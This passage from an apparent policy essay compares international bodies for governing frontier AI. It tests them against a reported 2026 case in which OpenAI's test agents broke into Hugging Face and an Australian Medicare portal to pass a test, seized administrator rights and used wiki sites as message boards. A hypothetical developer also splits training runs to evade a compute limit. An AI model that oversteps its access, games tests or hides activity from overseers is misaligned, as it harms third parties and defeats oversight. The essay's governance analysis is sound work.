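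A bad central body could be worse than none. Governments might point to it as proof that they are already dealing with AI and use it to block a better body. If it failed publicly, it could discredit later proposals. When many small institutions share the work, they are unlikely to all fail at once.

The objection is strongest against a permanent body whose founding treaty contains technical rules. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation, modules that members can add later, and sunset clauses, under which a body or rule expires unless members renew it. The FATF shows that a temporary body can do serious work. It operated under fixed-term mandates for 30 years, until its members made the mandate open-ended in 2019.

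Sunset clauses have drawbacks, however. Skilled testers may not leave secure jobs for an office that could close in five years, and a powerful member could demand concessions each time the mandate came up for renewal. Members could avoid some of these problems by making the staff permanent and letting only the technical standards expire.

### Capture by companies and strong states

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it should control. Roberts and colleagues think an AI version of the IAEA would be more at risk of capture than the original, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it. Lobbyists would also have a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as a warning.

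AI companies don't all want the same thing. They generally want less regulation or a role in writing it, and the American government's goals largely match theirs, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*. But at that meeting, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked the G20 for safety tests, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. A body that adopted either position would favor some companies over others, even if that position was right.

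Strong states can also capture an international body. The IMF, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful, but Cihon and colleagues suggest that they may simply have given American power an institutional form. An AI body that depended on the United States for money, models and chips could do the same.

Leaving the work to existing institutions does not remove the danger. Companies supply much of the expertice in technical standards bodies, though they have the least to gain from strict protections. The campaign group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by technology companies and civil society groups, in 2020 because it saw no change in the companies' attitudes. Large companies and rich governments also have an advantage over small countries and charities because they can send people to every meeting. According to Ramos, nobody from civil society spoke at the Security Council's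 AI debate, and the only speakers from the Global South represented member countries.

Regulatory capture is a risk for any body, new or old, but it does more damage where one body holds most of the power. Members could limit this risk by funding the body through fixed contributions instead of company money, and by restricting how soon staff may move to the companies they test.

### Another forum to choose from

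Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever organisation is likely to give the most favourable result. In the best-known case, developed countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised UN agency and later to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues add that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind. Companies can forum shop too. Roberts and colleagues count four international organisations that have worked on technical standards for AI, so a firm can follow the one it likes best.

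Any new body that leaves the existing ones in place adds another forum to choose from. This objection is weaker for a unit inside an existing organisation and hardly applies to a body that replaces several others, though governments seldom close an organisation to make room for a new one.

A new forum is sometimes the only way past a deadlock. When UN weapons talks failed to ban landmines, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated outside them and produced the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty was still worth having because many other countries had used landmines. A treaty on frontier training runs would have almost nothing to limit if the United States and China stayed out.

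### Ratification and the size of the membership

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks have also slowed as membership has grown. Cihon and colleagues compare a 1947 round, in which 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, with one that began in 1986, in which 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. They expect talks on AI to be especially hard because a few states have far more at stake and know far more than the rest.

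An eight-year wait could make a technical rule useless. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, eight years would cut it by a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP when governments sign a treaty would then take about

10²⁵ ÷ 6,561 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

when the treaty enters into force. A single H100 chip at 40% of its top speed could do that in about 44 days. The trend may well slow down before then, but even half as many years at this rate would cut the figure by a factor of 81.

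Slow ratification is a drawback only for a body that needs a treaty, and even a treaty can start faster. The IEA's founders applied their agreement provisionally from November 1974, although it did not enter into force until January 1976. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues see this as a large concession to a country whose participation proved temporary.

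The Paris compromise illustrates the dilemma of breadth and depth, in which a body can have many members or strict rules, but rarely both. This is a serious objection to a universal agency with the power to stop a training run, but much less so to a universal body that only gathers evidence. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* criticizes the UN for designing many of its procedures in the age of telegrams, yet the UN's scientific panel produced its first assessment five months after the General Assembly appointed its members.

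At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends in December, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, so he won't be in office to lead the work. A year is a realistic deadline for a political text but far too short for a treaty with inspectors.

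### One central body or a network

Scholars have debated whether to centralise AI governance since before today's frontier models existed. Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the degree to which one institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental governance is spread across hundreds of separate agreements.

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" finds that a central body has more political power and costs less to take part in. The WTO, for example, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. The disadvantages are that a central body can be slow and brittle, and that it is hard to combine wide membership with demanding rules. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either a central body or several separate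 ones. The paper concludes that an adaptable body with a coherent, manageable set of issues could be worth having, but a badly designed one that members cannot change would be worse than fragmentation.

According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's later book on the subject, he is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the techniques have both civilian and military uses or don't correspond neatly to particular harms. A body that dealt with compute or test results would avoid that problem.

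Roberts and colleagues oppose a central agency more firmly. They describe AI governance as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that mostly work separately. Their first priority is to strengthen it by having these institutions align their goals, share information and agree on ways to settle conflicts. The OECD could supply expertise on AI's economic and social effects, under a G20 mandate intended to make its work more acceptable to countries outside the OECD. Creating new bodies to fill the remaining gaps would be a second priority.

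Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their model. After the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong global agreement, governments, cities and companies increasingly acted at their own levels, informed by a scientific panel. Roberts and colleagues admit that rivalry between states is a bigger obstacle for AI. The climate record is also less encouraging than they suggest, since global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2009. And climate damage builds up over decades, which leaves time for loose cooperation to improve, whereas a cyberattack can spread in hours.

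They also argue that the nuclear model does not fit, because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. This is true of most AI but doubtful for frontier training, because so few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Their case is therefore strong against an agency for AI in general but weaker against one for compute.

Although the two papers reach different conclusions, both allow for a new body that fills a well-defined gap. They differ mainly on how much evidence of a gap governments should wait for. Cihon and colleagues proposed watching whether institutions' rules conflict, whether institutions coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own.

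In 2026 the FSB's chair wanted global action on safe releases, while G20 ministers favoured national policies. Coordination had better results, as the G7's work with the OECD shows, but no institution took responsibility for deciding what should happen when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, likewise find that the world has no agile, coordinated mechanism for responding to AI risks. They wrote for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and favour a system centred on the UN, which would draw lessons from nuclear inspections, climate science, trade disputes and the reporting of disease outbreaks. A single agency with all four functions would have the breadth that Roberts and colleagues consider unworkable, but the UN could divide those functions among several offices.

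Dennis Snower, who founded the Global Solutions Initiative, would rather adapt the G20 than create a new body. In *Preparing for a new G20 alignment*, he suggests that Britain use its presidency to make coalitions a formal part of the G20, so that some members could act on AI safety or data standards without waiting for the rest. Such coalitions could start in 2027 without a treaty, but they would still need someone to test models and receive incident reports after Britain hands over the presidency.

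## How four designs would handle the same incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face and into a portal run by an Australian government agency. The two break-ins are a good test of institutional designs because detailed dates are public and the victims found out in such different ways. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, while the Australian agency learned of its own from an email almost three months later.

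### What happened and when

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents reached the public internet on 8 July while working on a cybersecurity test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI made the link on 20 July and announced it the next day.

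The Australian case began earlier, when an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days later. Some accounts use the US date of the access, 18 June, which gives 84 days when counted to the Australian date of the email.

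| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim detects it | By 16 July | Never, until OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| Detailed account appears | 26 August | 23 November |

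OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut it down and added safeguards, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### The reporting rule matters as much as the institution

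None of the four designs existed for frontier AI in 2026, so what follows is inference from how comparable bodies work. To keep the comparison fair, we assume that under every design a developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, the outer limit in both the European code and California's law. The designs differ in who receives the report and what the recipient can do. The host state is the United States, where OpenAI is based.

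The 15-day rule would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public after one day. In the Medicare case the deadline would have been 27 August, which OpenAI missed by two weeks. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

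A rule that also covered near misses could have done much more. A five-day deadline for OpenAI to report the 5 July discovery would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the shorter deadline would have helped only if the recipient had understood the report and acted overnight.

The rule would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on the developer's judgement. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication with one another in early July. If the rule had required them to report anything "serious", they might have reported nothing. A specific trigger, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, would have been harder to miss.

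Both cases also involved unreleased models, and OpenAI never intended to release the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A body that tests models only before release, as Canada proposes, might never have tested it. Each design below is therefore assumed to cover models that developers use internally.

### The G20 alone

If G20 leaders had already promised that every member would require prompt incident reports, OpenAI would have reported only if Congress or a state legislature had written that promise into law. The report would have gone to the American authority chosen by that legislature. The G20 has no office that could receive a copy, so other governments would have learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack when the public did, on 21 July.

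Nobody outside the United States could have insisted on examining the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit therefore excluded the 27 June alert and the agents' administrator access of 5 July.

Only OpenAI or the American government could have ordered a halt. The government can act quickly when it wants to, as its June directive to Anthropic showed. If it had refused to order one, other members could have raised the matter at the technology ministers' meeting in early September, six weeks after OpenAI traced the attack, or at the leaders' summit in December, almost five months after. But the United States held the presidency and could have kept the matter off both agendas.

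This design is close to what happened, so less of the answer is guesswork. The Carolina Principles that ministers adopted on 2 September do not cover incident reports. Australia raised its own case directly with the company.

### A board of national AI regulators

Under a board modelled on the FSB, OpenAI would have reported to the American regulator, which would have warned the other members in confidence. That could take only a day or two, because regulators who already work together can call each other without waiting for a formal finding.

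The board would have been most useful to Australia. OpenAI sent its September email to a public inbox for security tips, where the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. If each country had a named contact, the warning would at least have reached someone who knew what to do with it.

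The board could not have examined the model or stopped it. The American regulator could have done both if American law allowed it. Other members could have asked OpenAI for a briefing, as the FSB reportedly did with Anthropic, and compared what they heard.

If the US government had refused to act, the other regulators would have had to rely on their own laws. Australia plans a regulator that can penalise companies and evaluate models independently, under legislation due in parliament in 2027. It could fine OpenAI for reporting late, but it would struggle to inspect an unreleased model in an American data centre. Banning the model from the Australian market would have no effect, because it was never on sale there. Several regulators could together threaten to restrict OpenAI's other products, though businesses in their own countries use those products.

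A board also depends on the home regulator to pass on bad news about its own country's companies. After an attack on a third party, the regulator has good reasons to do so, because the victim already knows something is wrong and other governments will be angry if they find out later. Those reasons are weaker when nobody else has noticed the incident.

### Peer review with a public list

Peer reviewers examine governments, usually long after the event. In July they would not have received a report, seen a model or ordered a halt. They could have helped only by pushing governments to close gaps in their laws before the agents got out.

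A review in 2025 might well have criticised Australia, the eventual victim, as well as the developer's host country, because Australia had plenty of gaps. The agent's access broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also promised to investigate why government systems had failed to detect the intruder, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

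Embarrassment moved Australia faster than any review would have. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the breach became public, the government accepted 18 recommendations. Under one, it would consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and under another it would explore legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A country on the FATF's grey list often takes years to complete its reforms. But Australia acted because it had suffered a breach, and a peer review would be meant to persuade governments that have not.

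The review would have gone ahead even if the host state had refused. Under consensus minus one, the other members could have published a finding that American reporting rules were inadequate, and even put the United States on a list. A listing probably would not have changed much, because few companies would drop OpenAI or its American competitors the way banks drop small, risky clients.

### A treaty agency with inspection rights

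OpenAI would have reported to the American authorities, and a treaty would have required them to inform the agency. This requirement has an encouraging precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to notify the IAEA and affected countries of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They could act that quickly partly because the IAEA already existed.

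The agency could then have sent inspectors. In countries that accept the IAEA's stricter rules, its inspectors can generally demand access to a site with 24 hours' notice. With similar rights, an AI agency could have questioned staff, read logs and tested the model that OpenAI had locked away. It could also have chosen which weeks to examine, which matters because OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. In early September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also used wiki sites as message boards, but only after a news report about it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

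Inspectors who asked in late July for the agents' June records might have found the Australian break-in before OpenAI did, but only with luck or a great deal of computing power. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said its search for similar incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, AISI's yearly budget of about $80 million would last about 160 days. Realistically, an agency would have to order the company to search its own records and then check samples of the results itself.

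Even this agency probably could not have ordered a halt. The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor, and if the agency had reported the incident to the UN Security Council, the United States could have vetoed any action. A treaty could give an AI agency the power to suspend a training run for a few days, but governments have been reluctant to give such powers to foreign officials. If the United States had refused entry, the agency could have declared it in breach, and countries that supply chips or equipment could have decided whether to respond.

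In this case, lacking the power to order a halt would have mattered little after 20 July, because OpenAI stopped the test that day and shut down the model within the week. A halt would have been valuable between 27 June and 10 July, but only OpenAI knew then that there was a reason for one.

### What each design gains and gives up

The table describes each body once it is running. Its entries are judgements, and a different charter could change several of them.

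| | G20 alone | Board of regulators | Peer review and list | Treaty agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to months | Days, if the home regulator cooperates | A year or more | Days for a report or inspection |
| Authority | None over companies | Only members' own legal powers | Public criticism and listing | Right to inspect, but probably not to order a halt |
| Breadth of membership | 21 members | Countries that have an AI regulator | Potentially 200 jurisdictions, like the FATF's network | Open to all, but weak without the United States and China |
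| Protection of secrets | Good, because it collects few | Fair; many agencies share confidential warnings | Good; examiners mostly study laws and procedures | Hardest; inspectors see models and security flaws |
| Cost | Lowest | Low, with a few dozen staff | Moderate, with travelling examiners | Highest, with inspectors and computing power |
| Ease of correcting a bad rule | A new text each year, by consensus | New guidance within months | Hard during a round of reviews | Slow if the rule is in the treaty |

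The board offers the best value for an attack that lasts three days. Other governments mainly need a quick, confidential warning, and a board can provide one without a treaty or a large staff. The agency could add an independent investigation, which the July attack lacked, but would cost much more.

An investigation would also create a security problem, because a full account of an attack describes flaws that other attackers could use before anyone repairs them. OpenAI privately told the maker of the affected software about one such flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before it published its report. An agency would have to protect many secrets of that kind, along with access to the model.

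The board's membership would also be too narrow. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. Many countries have no AI regulator and would have no seat on the board, so the board would need to pass its warnings to non-members.

### A slow breach of a compute limit

Now change the case. Suppose the United States and China have agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all the training that the model receives. A developer has the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, which perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. When the 90 days are over, it keeps training the same model for another 90, and then another, and reports each round as a separate run. Every report is below the limit. The model passes it after

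10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or on day 290.

This breach has no victim like Hugging Face to raise the alarm. The developer wants to continue, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stop. The host state may quietly approve, because a stronger model gives it an advantage over its rival. Relying on the home regulator was the board's great strength in July, when that regulator had reasons to warn others, but it is the board's main weakness here.

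Inspectors, by contrast, get many chances. Suppose they visit once a month, and each visit has a 25% chance of revealing that the rounds belong together. Six visits fall between the end of the first round and day 290, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82%.

The same schedule would be almost useless against a three-day attack. A monthly visit has about a 10% chance of falling within those three days and, if it does, a 25% chance of revealing anything, so the chance of detection is about 2.5%. The 82% estimate is optimistic if the developer has falsified its logs well, because inspectors who miss the falsification on one visit may miss it on every visit.

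Peer review also works better in this case. Examiners would probably not catch this developer, but they could ask whether its regulator adds up successive rounds of training. If it doesn't, they would have found a loophole open to every developer in the country. A year-long review is tolerable for a loophole that stays open for years, though it would be far too slow for an attack.

The G20 gains little from the slower pace. The breach would last long enough for a summit to discuss it, but leaders would have no evidence of their own, and the accused country could block any text that mentioned it.

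Two rankings change as a result, with 1 the best:

| | G20 alone | Board of regulators | Peer review and list | Treaty agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, three-day attack | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Speed, slow breach | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of secrets, three-day attack | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Protection of secrets, slow breach | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Speed here means the time until other governments have reliable information to act on. The agency now protects secrets better than the board, reversing their earlier order, because inspectors no longer need to see the model or any security flaw. They can count chips and read logs on the developer's premises and take away only a total. A board would have to circulate the developer's documents among its members to reach the same confidence.

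The agency still ranks first on authority, and authority now matters much more. If the host state refuses entry, its rival has a strong hint that something is wrong and can abandon the limit in response, without a Security Council vote. In the earlier example, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty had to be at least 1, so with an 82% chance of detection, a penalty of about 1.2 would be enough unless the temptation to cheat were larger.

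The order for cost, breadth and ease of correction stays the same, but the difficulty of correction is a serious problem for the agency. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP on the first day of the breach would take only about 4.2 × 10²⁵ by day 290. A developer could then build it legally while inspectors were still investigating the first case. A limit written into the treaty would become outdated unless members could change the number without ratifying the treaty again.
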